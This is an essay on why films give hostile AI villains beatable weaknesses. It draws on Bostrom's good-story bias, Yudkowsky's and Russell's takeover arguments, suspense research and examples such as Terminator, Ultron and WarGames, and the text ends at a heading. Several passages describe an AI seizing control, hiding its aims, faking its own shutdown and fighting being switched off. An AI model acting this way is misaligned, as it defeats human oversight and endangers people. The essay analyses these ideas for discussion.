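# AI villains that can be beaten: why stories need them and what audiences may learn from them

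## What is the complaint about AI villains that can be beaten?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems control what happens in the world instead of humans. Science fiction writers have written about it for more than a century. In the Czech play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", manufactured workers revolt and kill most of humanity. In the *Terminator* films, which began in 1984, a defence computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors with robot soldiers.

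The complaint is that audiences see beatable antagonists on screen and come away underrating capable adversaries. A beatable antagonist is a villain that the plot gives the heroes some way to defeat. A capable adversary can plan, hide its aims and avoid obvious mistakes at least as well as skilled humans can. People who write about the risks of real AI tend to have this kind of opponent in mind, or a more extreme one, superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

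Three features of film machines draw most of the criticism. First, they make mistakes their enemies can exploit. In *Transcendence* (2014), a scientist's uploaded mind copies itself across the internet and pays for its own improvement by trading stocks. Its opponents then defeat it with a virus built from its source code, which a mind of that ability would presumably have rewritten long before. Second, film machines fight at human scale. Skynet commands a nuclear arsenal, yet in *The Terminator* (1984) it sends one humanoid killer back in time to murder one woman, which leads to a chase with guns and trucks. Third, a few people can defeat them. In *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* (2021), a voice assistant named PAL turns the world's robots against humanity, and a quarrelling family on a road trip stops it.

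Films shrink the cast of real events in the same way. Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* gives the example of *The Imitation Game*, in which Alan Turing and about six mathematicians design, build and run the machine that breaks the German codes. In reality, thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, and hundreds of women operated the machines. This is a reasonable choice for a film, because it is hard to keep an audience in suspense with a cast of thousands or an enemy who cannot lose.

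Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked since 2001 on how to shape a powerful AI's preferences so that it does not kill everyone, makes the complaint in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He does not expect something "actually smart" to attack with marching robot armies, which would allow "a fun movie about us fighting them". He expects an uncaring, smarter entity to find a quick and reliable way to kill people and then use it. He cannot say what the method would be, and compares the situation to a game against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. A spectator can predict that Stockfish will win but not which moves it will make, because anyone who could predict its moves would play as well as Stockfish.

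Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, used the same comparison in the NZ Herald interview *Artificial intelligence*. He said that if machines are more intelligent than people, and people have given them objectives with disastrous side effects, humans would have no more power against them than players have against the best chess programs. Russell worries about machines that competently pursue a badly chosen goal, and he regards the film convention of a machine that becomes conscious and turns on its makers as a red herring. The chess comparison also points to a problem for screenwriters, who cannot script the winning moves of a mind much cleverer than their own. They write moves that a human could think of, so a human character can think of the reply.

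### Good-story bias

Much of this complaint goes back to a short passage in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of the dangers that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Near the end, Bostrom asked readers to suppose that people's sense of which futures are "plausible and realistic" comes from television, films and novels. He thought this reasonable, since much of what people hear about the future is fiction. Anyone who accepts the supposition should suspect that their intuitions overrate scenarios that make good stories, because those scenarios will feel more familiar and therefore more real. Bostrom called this good-story bias.

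He then asked when the reader had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without another civilisation replacing it. He wrote that this may be much more probable than human heroes repelling an invasion of monsters or robot warriors. It would not be much fun to watch, though, so few people film it, and audiences may dismiss it as too far-fetched to take seriously. He suggested giving more credence to boring scenarios and less to dramatic ones. This would shift probability towards the disasters that are hardest to turn into a story that sells, and it might also raise the estimated risk of existential disaster as a whole. Elsewhere in the paper, he noted that fiction seems to lean towards happy endings, and gave the film *Dr. Strangelove* and Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* as exceptions.

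Bostrom's argument depends on the supposition that fiction shifts people's estimates. He did not measure how far it does, and said only that the bias "could be quite powerful". He also called the data on how people misjudge risk ambiguous. He thought that even firm evidence about personal risks, such as evidence that motorists overrate their own driving, would need care before anyone applied it to human extinction.

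He also did not aim the passage at AI in particular. Robot warriors appear in it alongside monsters, as one example of a threat that heroes drive off. The AI disaster he describes earlier in the paper has no villain and no battle. Someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

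Yudkowsky quoted the passage in 2007, in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, on the site Read the Sequences, and he thought Bostrom's correction too weak. Adjusting for a known distortion still treats the story as a flawed forecast, when it isn't a forecast at all. A novelist has to choose specific details, such as the hero's weapon, and can't spread belief over many outcomes or admit ignorance as a forecaster can. Someone who opens a discussion of AI by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has therefore picked out one very detailed possibility on almost no evidence, without first asking which possibilities deserve attention.

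He also said that *The Matrix* brings to mind robot armies that defeat humans after a long struggle. People then start asking who would win and who should, instead of how many kinds of AI mind an engineer could build or how much depends on how the first one starts out. He objects here to the long struggle, which makes the two sides look closely matched, and not to a happy ending, since the machines win the war he describes.

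People who accuse others of thinking in film plots can face the same charge. Understanding AI argues that the best-known AI doom scenarios are oversimplified in the way films are. In Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014), a single system crosses a threshold, improves itself within days or even minutes, and gains power over the whole world, much like a comic-book villain. Understanding AI counters that real technologies advance through the gradual work of large teams, and that many copies of a powerful system would exist at once. A chess player with her own strong program has a much fairer fight against the machine than Yudkowsky's spectator would expect.

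This is a fair objection, since under Bostrom's rule people should give less credence to interesting and dramatic hypotheses, and a lone machine seizing the world in an afternoon is dramatic. But the rule cannot settle how a real contest would go, because that depends on what the machines can do. A scenario's resemblance to a film is a reason to distrust the feeling that it is plausible or the feeling that it is silly.

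### From the screen to public preparation

Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky spells out how a film could leave a society worse defended. For that to happen, four links have to hold:

1. Writers and studios select machines that heroes can beat.
2. Audiences absorb the pattern.
3. Their beliefs about real machines change as a result.
4. They prepare too little, or support governments that do.

The easiest part of the complaint to accept is that storytellers choose machines that can be beaten, and this choice has even become the subject of a film. Suzy Shepherd's short *Writing Doom*, which she discusses in the Future of Life Institute's *Suzy Shepherd on Imagining Superintelligence and "Writing Doom"* (2024), follows television writers who must make a superintelligence the "bad guy" of their next season. According to the synopsis on The Wiert Corner (2025), a personal blog, they need a newcomer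 with a doctorate in machine learning to help them work out how and why a superintelligence could be an antagonist at all. One difficulty is that humanity might not notice it existed.

The claim that audiences absorb the pattern usually rests on testimony. Reynolds (2023) quotes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru on the "huge power" of pop culture to shape people's thinking, and adds that the *Terminator* series has helped to form public perceptions of AI for almost 40 years. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of new technologies, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every early article about the group's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". These witnesses are experienced, but a picture of a Terminator in a newspaper reflects the choices of picture editors and doesn't establish what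 readers came to believe.

Yudkowsky gives the most careful account of how a film might change beliefs without anyone taking it literally. Viewers of the *Terminator* films did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the story's nuclear war. Yet when he raised the subject of very smart AI, people asked him whether it hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, in the tone they might use for an event on another planet. "The movie is not believed, but it is available," he wrote, referring to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. His evidence was his own conversations and the finding that a briefly glimpsed word can shift people's probability estimates. He reasoned that a two-hour film should have a larger effect, but that is a guess that only experiments on audiences can check.

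Proponents of this argument stress preparation because they expect no second attempt. Bostrom held that people cannot manage existential risks by trial and error, since nobody would be left to learn from the error, and Yudkowsky says the same of the first critical try at building a superintelligence. Someone who has watched resistance fighters lose many battles and then win the war may assume there will be time to learn from defeat.

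Watching machines that cannot lose would not necessarily make people prepare more. In a post about her next film, *Seat at the Table*, Shepherd writes that stories about AI, her own among them, tend to be "doomy to the point of demotivating". Such stories don't give audiences what psychologists call efficacy, the belief that one's own or a group's action can avert a threat. A beatable machine may give audiences false comfort about a fight, but it may also give them the sense that acting is worthwhile, which the complaint leaves out.

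### Fear of conflict and fear of defeat

Some critics of the *Terminator* films make what sounds like the opposite complaint, that the films make people too afraid. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* objects that scenarios of machines overthrowing humanity rest on a misunderstanding of AI and distract from more mundane and far likelier risks. Yudkowsky's view is that the films make people afraid of the wrong thing, an enemy they could fight.

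Both complaints can be true of the same film, because a film can change two separate beliefs. One is the chance of conflict, meaning the chance that a powerful AI acts against humanity at all. The other is the chance of defeat, meaning the chance that humans lose if it does. The chance of a takeover is the product of the two:

P(takeover) = P(conflict) × P(defeat, given conflict)

A film can make a viewer think conflict with AI is more likely while lowering her estimate of the overall danger. In an invented example, a viewer starts by putting the chance of conflict at 10% and the chance that humans would lose at 80%, so her chance of a takeover is 0.10 × 0.80, or 8%. She then sees a film in which a machine attacks and a handful of heroes destroy it. Afterwards she puts the chance of conflict at 20% and the chance that humans would lose at 30%, so her chance of a takeover falls to 0.20 × 0.30,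 or 6%. A pollster who asked only whether she worried about hostile AI would record her as more frightened.

Once her chance of conflict has doubled, her estimate of a takeover falls only if her chance of defeat drops below 40%. If the film had left the chance of defeat at 80%, her estimate would have doubled to 16%. So a critic who proved that films make machines look beatable would still have to show that this effect outweighs the alarm the same films cause.

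People who agree on the total risk can also want different things done about it. Someone who sees a 10% chance of conflict and an 80% chance of losing it has good reason to put effort into prevention, since little can be done once the conflict starts. Someone who sees a 40% chance of conflict and a 20% chance of losing it arrives at the same 8% total, but may sensibly ask for weapons and an emergency plan. If film-makers move audiences from the first view towards the second, they could weaken support for prevention without lowering anyone's estimate of the total risk.

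Defenders of the films tend to focus on why an AI would fight humans. Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* cites the version of the story in which Skynet learns so fast that its minders decide to shut it down, and it fights back because it cannot achieve its goals if it is dead. The article grants that this is not a serious treatment of how to align an AI with human aims, but argues that most people will never read *Superintelligence* and will remember scenes from the films. This is a reasonable defense of the *Terminator* series as an explanation of why a machine might turn on its makers, but it doesn't address what audiences learn about how the war would go. In the 1984 film, the human resistance has already beaten Skynet in the future, and Skynet sends its killer into the past because it has lost.

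## Why does drama need an antagonist that can lose?

Suspense is the tension an audience feels while an outcome it cares about is undecided, and a film has little of it if the machine is certain to win. The psychologists Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins described suspense as a mixture of fear of a bad outcome, hope for a good one and uncertainty about which will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Suspense* describes this as the standard account, on which people who know the outcome can't feel suspense. An antagonist that can't lose takes away the audience's hope, just as one that can't win takes away its fear, so writers have to place a villain somewhere between the two. Researchers have tried to work out where.

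### Slim chances

The media psychologist Dolf Zillmann thought suspense came mostly from fear. Viewers feel suspense when harm threatens characters they like, and they feel it most when they are almost, but not completely, sure the harm will come. So a drama has to dwell on bad outcomes that threaten people who deserve better.

The philosopher Noël Carroll reached a similar view by looking at the questions a plot raises, such as whether the hero will escape. He argued that suspense in popular fiction usually needs two opposed outcomes, of which "one is morally correct but unlikely and the other is evil and likely" (quoted in the class blog *narrative structure and suspense*, 2006). The film scholar David Bordwell concludes that an evil character creates little suspense when he will probably fail and plenty when he seems likely to succeed. Carroll thought horror was well suited to suspense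 because its attackers are so powerful.

On both accounts, a writer has good reason to make a hostile machine very strong. Naab and Sukalla (2019), in *Hero or villain?*, add that people follow a story by keeping several possible endings in mind. Suspense grows when the ending they want is unlikely, and grows further when they like the characters, but if that ending becomes impossible, they have nothing left to hope for.

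In *Factors Involved in Generating Suspense* (1982), Paul Comisky and Jennings Bryant tested how a hero's chance of survival affects suspense. They showed viewers versions of a chase sequence in which the hero seemed to have a 0%, 1%, 25%, 50% or 100% chance of surviving, and the viewers rated how much suspense they felt. The researchers also varied how much reason viewers had to like the hero, from neutral through mildly positive to strongly positive, which made 15 combinations, and they compared male and female viewers.

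Suspense was highest when the hero seemed to have about one chance in 100 of succeeding, and lowest when success or failure seemed certain. Viewers also felt more suspense the more they liked the hero.

The experiment is better evidence about the effect of certainty than about the ideal odds. Comisky and Bryant tested no odds between 1 and 25 in 100, so suspense could peak at 5 or 10, and none between an even chance and a sure escape. They also used only one kind of scene, a chase, and long odds may add more suspense to a chase than to other stories.

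Research on news stories gives some reason to suspect this. In 2007 Silvia Knobloch-Westerwick and Caterina Keplinger found that readers felt more suspense when a news report made a bad outcome likely for a likeable person. Other researchers repeated the design with 263 readers and two dramatic stories, a car accident and a kidnapping, and got similar results. Some of the effects did not hold up when they used duller subjects such as housing, working conditions and public transport, with 255 readers in one study and 599 in another. Across the studies, readers who thought a good ending was more likely also reported more suspense. This is only a correlation, and people absorbed in a story may become more hopeful about it, but it is the opposite of what Zillmann would expect.

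### A formula for suspense

*Suspense and Surprise*, by the economists Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), defines suspense mathematically. In its model, the audience assigns a probability to every possible outcome and revises it as the story goes on. A moment has more suspense the more the audience's beliefs could change at the next step, and more surprise the more they have just changed.

"Suspense and Surprise" compares two tennis matches, the semifinals of the 2011 US Open. Roger Federer held match points against Novak Djokovic and still lost, and the estimated chance of each man winning swung back and forth. Rafael Nadal dominated Andy Murray from the start, so viewers had little reason to change their minds about who would win.

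In symbols, the suspense at time t is

u( E[ Σ (μₜ₊₁ − μₜ)² ] )

μₜ is the probability the audience now gives to an outcome, and μₜ₊₁ is the probability it will give after the next step. The sum runs over the possible outcomes, and E averages over the ways the next step could go. The function u converts this variance into a level of feeling. It starts at zero and rises more and more slowly. In the baseline version, it is a square root.

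The simplest case is a single decisive scene. Suppose the audience gives the hero a probability p of beating the machine, and the scene settles the matter. With probability p the belief jumps up to 1, a move of 1 − p. With probability 1 − p it drops to 0, a move of p. The variance of the audience's next belief in a victory is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

| Hero's chance of winning (p) | Variance, p(1 − p) | Suspense in the square-root version, as a share of the maximum |
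|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.1875 | 87% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 20% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |

Suspense is highest when the fight is even and falls to zero when it is hopeless. Counting both victory and defeat doubles every variance but doesn't change the shares.

Experiments with card games support the formula. *The critical moment is coming* showed people identical sequences of cards in a game based on blackjack but gave them different understandings of the rules, so that the same card could matter a great deal to one player and little to another. The suspense people reported followed the formula. *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021), which used a blackjack task, also confirmed that the formula helps explain suspense. In *Enjoying the possibility of defeat*, Abuhamdeh, Csikszentmihalyi and Jalal (2015) had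 people play a competitive video game and varied how close the scores were. Players felt most competent when they won by a wide margin, but they enjoyed close games more, and suspense accounted for the difference.

The formula and the chase experiment may disagree about the best odds because blackjack has no likeable hero to fear for. In the formula, a hero with a 1% chance and a hero with a 99% chance produce the same suspense, because the audience's belief could move equally far in both cases, but someone who likes the hero will not feel the same about the two scenes. Ely and colleagues allow for an audience that wants a particular result, but they count the pleasure of getting it separately from suspense. They also let some outcomes carry more weight than others. In a story with only two outcomes, however, the extra weight raises the whole suspense curve and leaves its peak at an even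 chance.

The formula and Comisky and Bryant's results may also involve different probabilities. The formula requires the probability that viewers really believe. A viewer who learns that a film hero has one chance in 100 may think of other film heroes who survived such odds, and privately put the chance at a half. The scene would then be near the formula's peak after all. Comisky and Bryant's reported results don't rule this out.

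The experiment and the formula give consistent results when the hero is certain to lose. Suspense was at its lowest in the experiment, and it is zero in the formula.

### A whole film of suspense

Making a film longer doesn't create suspense if the hero has no chance of winning. A rational audience expects its next belief to equal its present one on average, since otherwise it would already have changed its mind. It follows that the expected variances of the audience's belief across all the scenes add up to p(1 − p), where p is the hero's chance at the start. If that chance is 1%, the total is 0.0099, whether the film has one scene or 100. When suspense is measured by the square root of each scene's expected variance, more scenes do raise the total, but it is still zero if the hero starts with no chance.

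Ely and colleagues also worked out how a storyteller should divide the total among scenes. Suspense should stay constant from scene to scene, and the audience should not learn the outcome until the last one. To achieve this, plot twists should become larger and rarer as the story goes on.

In a four-scene film where the heroes start with an even chance of beating the machine, the first scene should move their chance to 25% or 75%. If it falls to 25%, the second scene should most likely lower it to about 15%, with a 15% probability of a twist that raises it to 85%. If there is no twist, the third scene should most likely lower it to about 7%, with a 9% probability of a twist that raises it to 93%. If there is still no twist, the heroes win in the final scene 7% of the time.

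In thrillers, the heroes often fall further and further behind for three scenes out of four. If they enter the last scene with a 7% chance of winning, a rational audience would expect them to lose in about 14 films out of 15. Ely and colleagues make the same point about detective stories. If readers are 90% sure that the butler did it, the butler has to be guilty in 90% of such books. A victory from a 1% chance moves the audience's belief by 0.99, nearly twice as far as a victory in an even fight, and is always more exciting, so writers who like surprising people are tempted to let unlikely victories happen too often. But readers who notice will stop trusting the clues, and their beliefs will hardly move until the final page.

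Regular filmgoers don't seem to find most last stands dull, even though they know that the hero of an expensive action film is very likely to survive. Many rewatch films whose endings they remember. Philosophers call this the paradox of suspense, because suspense seems to require uncertainty. Carroll argues that people only have to imagine that the outcome is uncertain, so they can know that the hero will live and still be afraid at the thought that he won't.

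The psychologist Richard Gerrig argued instead that people absorbed in a story can't properly use what they know about its ending. Three experiments reported in *Suspense in the absence of uncertainty* fit this view. Readers had more trouble verifying that a well-known event had happened, such as George Washington's election as the first US president, after a short story put an obstacle in its way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerrig's explanation is hard to square with films such as *Speed* (1994), whose dangers each last several minutes, long enough for anyone to remember how they end. The philosopher Robert Yanal denies there is anything to explain. He thinks people who report suspense on a second viewing have mislabelled their anticipation.

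If Carroll or Gerrig is right, a machine doesn't need a realistic chance of losing or of winning. The story only has to make both outcomes imaginable while it lasts. Film-makers can therefore give a machine overwhelming power, tell the audience that the odds are hopeless, and still have it lose at the end. So the odds stated in a film are a poor guide to what its viewers expect.

Aaron Smuts, a philosopher of art, raises a more serious difficulty for the idea that drama needs a beatable antagonist. He thinks that suspense comes from being unable to act on a strong desire to change what is about to happen, and that it doesn't require uncertainty. In *Psycho* (1960), Marion Crane chats with the motel owner who will soon murder her. The scene is only mildly tense on a first viewing, but people who know what is coming find it much more suspenseful. They want to shout at her to get out, even though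 they know she won't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises doubts about this theory too, because some suspenseful scenes don't seem to frustrate any desire of the audience's. In one such scene, from *Michael Clayton*, two thugs hurry to plant a tracking device in the hero's car.

Still, the *Psycho* example is convincing within its limits. A storyteller can get suspense out of a doomed character if the audience knows more than she does. A film could do the same with a machine that has already won, by showing viewers its plan and then following the people who haven't noticed. Smaller questions can also stay open in a lost war, such as whether one family will reach the coast. So suspense needs either an open question or an audience that sees the danger and can't warn the characters, and a possible human victory is only the most convenient way to create it.

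### Turns in the plot

Another problem is that very little can change in a story if the machine never makes a mistake. Since Aristotle, writers on drama have prized the reversal, a sudden turn from good fortune to bad or from bad to good. Knight, Rocklage and Bart (2024), in *Narrative reversals and story success*, tested whether stories with more reversals do better with audiences.

The researchers started with the subtitles of 3,713 films, most of them released between 1990 and 2022. They used a standard word list to score each word from −4 to +4, with "doomed" at −3.2 and "lovely" at 2.8. They then averaged the scores over a moving five-minute window to trace a line through the film, and an algorithm found the points where the line's trend changed direction. The average film had between 14 and 15 such reversals.

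Films with more reversals, and with larger ones, had higher ratings on IMDb. A film with about three more reversals than average scored about 0.17 stars higher on a ten-star scale. The gap shrank to 0.09 stars after Knight and colleagues controlled for budget, length, genre, year and several other features. They estimate a difference of 1.4 stars between films with the fewest reversals and films with the most, about what they would expect from an extra $40 million of budget.

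The same pattern appeared in 19,339 television episodes, where those with the most reversals were rated 0.35 of a star higher than those with the fewest. It also held within a single series, so it doesn't merely reflect good shows having good writers. Among 8,663 novels on Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly older books, those with the most reversals had roughly 110% more downloads than those with the fewest.

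These effects are real but small. The number and size of reversals on their own explained about 2% of the variation in film ratings and 0.3% of the variation in ratings of television episodes. Knight and colleagues say they can't establish cause, because they observed market outcomes and did not alter any stories. Their sample also contains only stories that somebody thought worth releasing.

The study of story reversals measured the tone of words and did not look at villains, so applying its results to hostile machines is an inference, though a fairly natural one. One of its examples of a reversal is the scene in *Iron Man 2* in which the villain is about to kill the hero's girlfriend with explosive drones and the hero flies in to save her. Every such rescue needs a gap in the villain's plan. If an antagonist foresees everything, the heroes' fortunes only fall. The quick, quiet killing that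 Yudkowsky expects from a superintelligence would give a screenwriter a single reversal, because nobody would be left alive for another.

None of this requires the antagonist to lose in the end. Knight and colleagues use *Romeo and Juliet* to explain what a reversal is, and its lovers die. In their film results, scripts with more negative wording on average even had slightly higher ratings once they took other features into account. A capable AI villain could also create reversals itself by hiding its aims and letting people believe they have switched it off, which would give the audience half an hour of relief before the characters' fortunes fall sharply. Films with clever villains use false victories of this kind, but these take more work to write than a villain's mistake.

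### Why the villain usually has to lose as well

The evidence so far favours an antagonist that could lose, or at least one that suffers setbacks. Zillmann's account also gives a reason for it to lose in the end. Hope and fear build while the outcome is open, then become strong pleasure when the story takes the desired turn. The summary on IDSwiki, an academic wiki, gives the example of a wedding for the hero and death for the antagonist in the final shoot-out. Zillmann thought that bodily arousal left over from the fear made the relief more intense. On this account, viewers don't get that relief if the machine wins.

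People also like to see wrongdoers punished, even from an early age. *Understanding Developmental Differences in the Appeal of Narratives* (Lewis, 2012) describes a 1975 experiment by Zillmann and Bryant in which children saw a story about a bad prince who locks a good prince in a dungeon to get his half of the kingdom. The good prince escapes and either forgives his rival and shares the kingdom, banishes him, or drives him out in bonds under threat of death. Children of seven and eight preferred banishment, which they thought fair, while four-year-olds enjoyed the harshest ending most.

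Adults can accept an unjust ending, but they seem to have to think about it. Lewis reports earlier work with colleagues in which adults took longer to judge a story when a caring character met an undeserved bad end. He thinks the delay shows that two moral feelings were in conflict. An ending that punishes the villain and spares the good doesn't require this effort, and a studio that has spent $100 million will usually prefer that kind of ending.

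Hollywood's Production Code also discouraged films in which villains win. The major studios adopted it in 1930 and enforced it strictly from 1934 until a ratings system replaced it in 1968. It forbade films to create sympathy for crime or evil, and in practice its administrators expected wrongdoers to be punished by the end. In the stage version of *The Bad Seed*, a murderous little girl gets away with her crimes, but in the 1956 film, lightning kills her. Although the Code ended long before the *Terminator* films, it may have helped shape the genre's conventions.

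Commercial caution can have the same effect without any rule. *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* (1956) was meant to end with its hero on a highway, shouting warnings about the alien duplicates at drivers who ignore him. The studio wanted something more hopeful, so the finished film has an extra scene in which doctors finally believe him and call the FBI. Frank Oz's *Little Shop of Horrors* (1986) originally ended as the stage musical does, with a man-eating plant devouring the two leads, and added a sequence in which the plant's offspring overrun American cities. Preview audiences hated it, so Oz shot a new ending in which the hero electrocutes the plant and the couple survive. He later explained the difference between the stage and film audiences' reactions by saying that actors who die on stage come back to take a bow, while in a film they stay dead.

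James Cameron made the human victory in *Terminator 2* (1991) less certain by changing the ending. He had filmed an epilogue set in a peaceful Washington in 2029, with Sarah Connor as an old woman and her son as a senator, which would have confirmed that humanity had won for good. He cut it and ended with a dark road and a voice-over about an unknown future, though the epilogue later appeared on home-video editions. The new ending also left room for a sequel, which needs an antagonist that loses without disappearing, and *Terminator 3* (2003) revealed that the war had only been postponed.

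McG, the director of *Terminator Salvation* (2009), has described an earlier version in which John Connor dies and the resistance puts his face on Marcus, a man with a machine body, so that its fighters will not lose their symbol. In the released film, Marcus gives up his heart for a transplant and Connor lives. The change kept alive a character audiences knew, but neither ending settles the fight with Skynet.

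By the last act of *Transcendence* (2014), a scientist's uploaded mind can heal the sick, control human bodies and repair almost any damage, and its opponents have no believable way to overpower it. The writers therefore have it choose to lose. The scientist's wife, badly wounded, brings him a virus that would destroy him. He can either heal her or take in the virus and save a friend whom his enemies are threatening to kill, and he knowingly takes the virus. The ending also suggests that he had meant well all along.

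## How do films make a powerful machine beatable?

The uploaded scientist in *Transcendence* loses because he agrees to. Most hostile machines don't, so writers have to give the heroes an opening. Usually, the machine doesn't do everything it could under the story's own rules. Some stories explain why carefully, while others give no reason.

Stuart Armstrong, then an AI researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, told Empire in 2023 that "All AI movies get it really, really wrong". He said this was because humans make these films for other humans and generally about humans. Many of the human characters' chances to win do come from machines behaving like people, for example by being swayed by an argument or stopping to talk to someone who has come to switch them off.

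### A body that can be fought

In *The Terminator*, Skynet has put the survivors of its nuclear war in extermination camps and acquired a time machine by 2029. It sends a lone killer to Los Angeles in 1984 to murder Sarah Connor before she gives birth to John, the future leader of the human resistance.

In *The Terminator*, Skynet sends a machine back to 1984 to kill Sarah Connor before she gives birth to John, the future resistance leader. Kyle Reese, the soldier who follows it back to protect her, explains that Skynet has already lost by 2029, so killing John then would be too late. Only living tissue can make the journey, so the Terminator, a metal skeleton under real skin, arrives naked and has to find guns in 1984. The war destroyed most records, and Skynet knows little about Sarah except her name and city. The Terminator therefore looks up the local Sarah Connors and starts killing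 them one by one. The murders reach the news, which puts the right Sarah on her guard.

The plan makes sense as a last gamble by the losing side, but the Terminator's tactics make less sense. It can imitate any voice, and it once tricks Sarah into revealing where she is by posing as her mother. Otherwise it tends to come straight at her, firing, so Reese and Sarah can fight it as they would a very tough man. Reese dies blowing it apart with a pipe bomb, and Sarah crushes what is left in a hydraulic press.

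James Cameron dreamed of a metal torso dragging itself out of an explosion with kitchen knives, and set out to write something like the slasher film *Halloween*. A slasher needs a killer who attacks in person, which largely explains why the machine in *The Terminator* does. Cameron has also admitted that Arnold Schwarzenegger made no sense as a machine designed to pass unnoticed among humans, because anyone would spot him in a crowd. If audiences like what they are watching, he said, "they don't care if it goes against what's likely".

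A machine that can leave its body is harder for writers to make beatable. In *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), the inventor Tony Stark tries to create a peacekeeping program, but the result, Ultron, decides to exterminate humanity. Ultron escapes through the internet and runs many robot bodies at once, so destroying one doesn't stop it. It also tries to get nuclear launch codes. Getting them would end the story quickly, so the writers have Stark's software assistant, which Ultron believes it has destroyed, secretly keep changing them.

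Ultron turns to a slower plan. It fits engines beneath a city and lifts it into the sky, intending to drop it like an asteroid. The city has to climb for some time before its fall would wipe out humanity, and Ultron masses its robots around the controls. This gives the heroes a deadline and a place to fight. Vision, an android whose body Ultron had meant for itself, cuts Ultron off from the internet. After that, Ultron can survive only in its robots, which the Avengers can destroy by hand.

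### One place to strike

*Terminator 2* makes Skynet's existence depend on the contents of one laboratory. Skynet sends a second assassin, the T-1000, to kill John Connor as a boy. The T-1000 is made of liquid metal, heals its bullet wounds within seconds and can take the shape of people it touches. The resistance sends a reprogrammed Terminator of the old model to protect John. This Terminator has files on Skynet's history, and it tells Sarah that an engineer named Miles Dyson will design the processor that makes Skynet possible. Dyson is working from a damaged chip and a metal arm, which his company kept after the first Terminator was crushed in the press.

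In Terminator 2, Skynet can reach into the past, so it could presumably protect its own beginnings, but it leaves the chip under ordinary company security and has the T-1000 chase a ten-year-old. The heroes win Dyson over, steal the chip and the arm, and blow up the laboratory. Dyson dies in the raid. The chip, the arm and the T-1000 all end up in a vat of molten metal at a steel mill. The friendly Terminator asks Sarah to lower it in as well, because its own chip could be used to build Skynet again.

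Nobody in *Terminator 2* explains why Skynet left the laboratory unprotected. A generous viewer could blame haste, since Skynet was losing a war. The larger convenience is that the heroes can prevent a nuclear war by destroying one chip and one company's research. *Terminator 3* removes this convenience. John Connor looks for Skynet's central computer and learns that there isn't one, because Skynet is software running on machines everywhere.

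Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008) has the simplest version of the device. An autopilot called AUTO steers the ship where the surviving humans live, and for centuries it has followed a secret order never to return to Earth. A switch on its casing returns the ship to manual control, and the captain only has to stand up and reach it.

### A contradiction

By the mid-1960s, television was joking about computers that could not make sense of what they were told. The robot in the comedy *My Living Doll* (1964) used "does not compute" as a catchphrase, and the robot in *Lost in Space* soon made it more popular. *Star Trek* used the idea seriously, and Captain Kirk destroyed several computers by arguing with them.

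In "The Changeling" (1967), the computer is Nomad, a space probe about a metre long. It has killed all four billion inhabitants of a star system, and each of its energy bolts is as strong as 90 of the torpedoes on Kirk's ship, the *Enterprise*. Its purpose is to "sterilise" whatever is imperfect. It spares the ship only because it mistakes Kirk for its maker, the scientist Jackson Roykirk.

Kirk almost loses this advantage by telling Nomad that he, its supposed creator, is one of the "biological units" it despises. Nomad reads his medical file, confirms that he is flawed and shuts down the ship's life support. Kirk then gets it to agree that it must sterilise everything that is in error, without exception. He tells it that it has made three errors by mistaking him for Roykirk, failing to notice the mistake and failing to sterilise itself. While Nomad struggles with this, the crew beam it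 into space, where it explodes.

In the story, Nomad's faults come from damage. A meteor wrecked its memory, and the probe then merged with an alien machine built to sterilise soil samples, which turned an explorer into an exterminator. Kirk calls it "space-happy". Even so, reviewer Torie Atkinson asks in Reactor's *The Changeling* why Nomad doesn't conclude that Kirk is imperfect and therefore the one in error. It's a good question, because Nomad has just read the medical evidence. Nomad could also have corrected its mistake and carried on. According to Reactor, an early draft had Kirk feed the probe all the literature in the ship's computer, so that the illogic would make it destroy itself.

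"The Ultimate Computer" (1968) gives a better reason for a similar ending. The M-5, a computer on trial as the ship's commander, treats a war game as a real attack. It kills 53 people on one friendly ship and everyone aboard another, and it surrounds itself with a force field so that nobody can disconnect it. Kirk asks its purpose, which is to protect lives, and gets it to accept that it has committed murder and must die, so it shuts itself down. Its designer, Richard Daystrom, had copied patterns from his own mind into the machine, so it makes some sense for the M-5 to have his conscience.

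In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager persuades the machine rather than confusing it. The American military has put a computer in charge of its nuclear missiles because too many launch officers refused to turn their keys during a drill. David Lightman breaks into the system with a password left by its creator, "Joshua", the name of the creator's dead son, and starts what he thinks is a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer plays to win and doesn't distinguish the game from a real war. It begins to work out the launch codes by trial and error, and the generals dare not switch it off, because the missile silos are set to fire if a shutdown suggests that headquarters has been destroyed.

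The computer could launch as soon as it has the codes, but it keeps learning from every game it plays. David has it play noughts and crosses against itself, and every game ends in a draw. The computer applies the lesson to nuclear war, runs through its war plans without finding a winner, and gives up. Unlike Nomad, it keeps its goal but learns that nothing it can do will achieve it. The method wouldn't work on a machine whose goal was to kill people.

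### A blind spot

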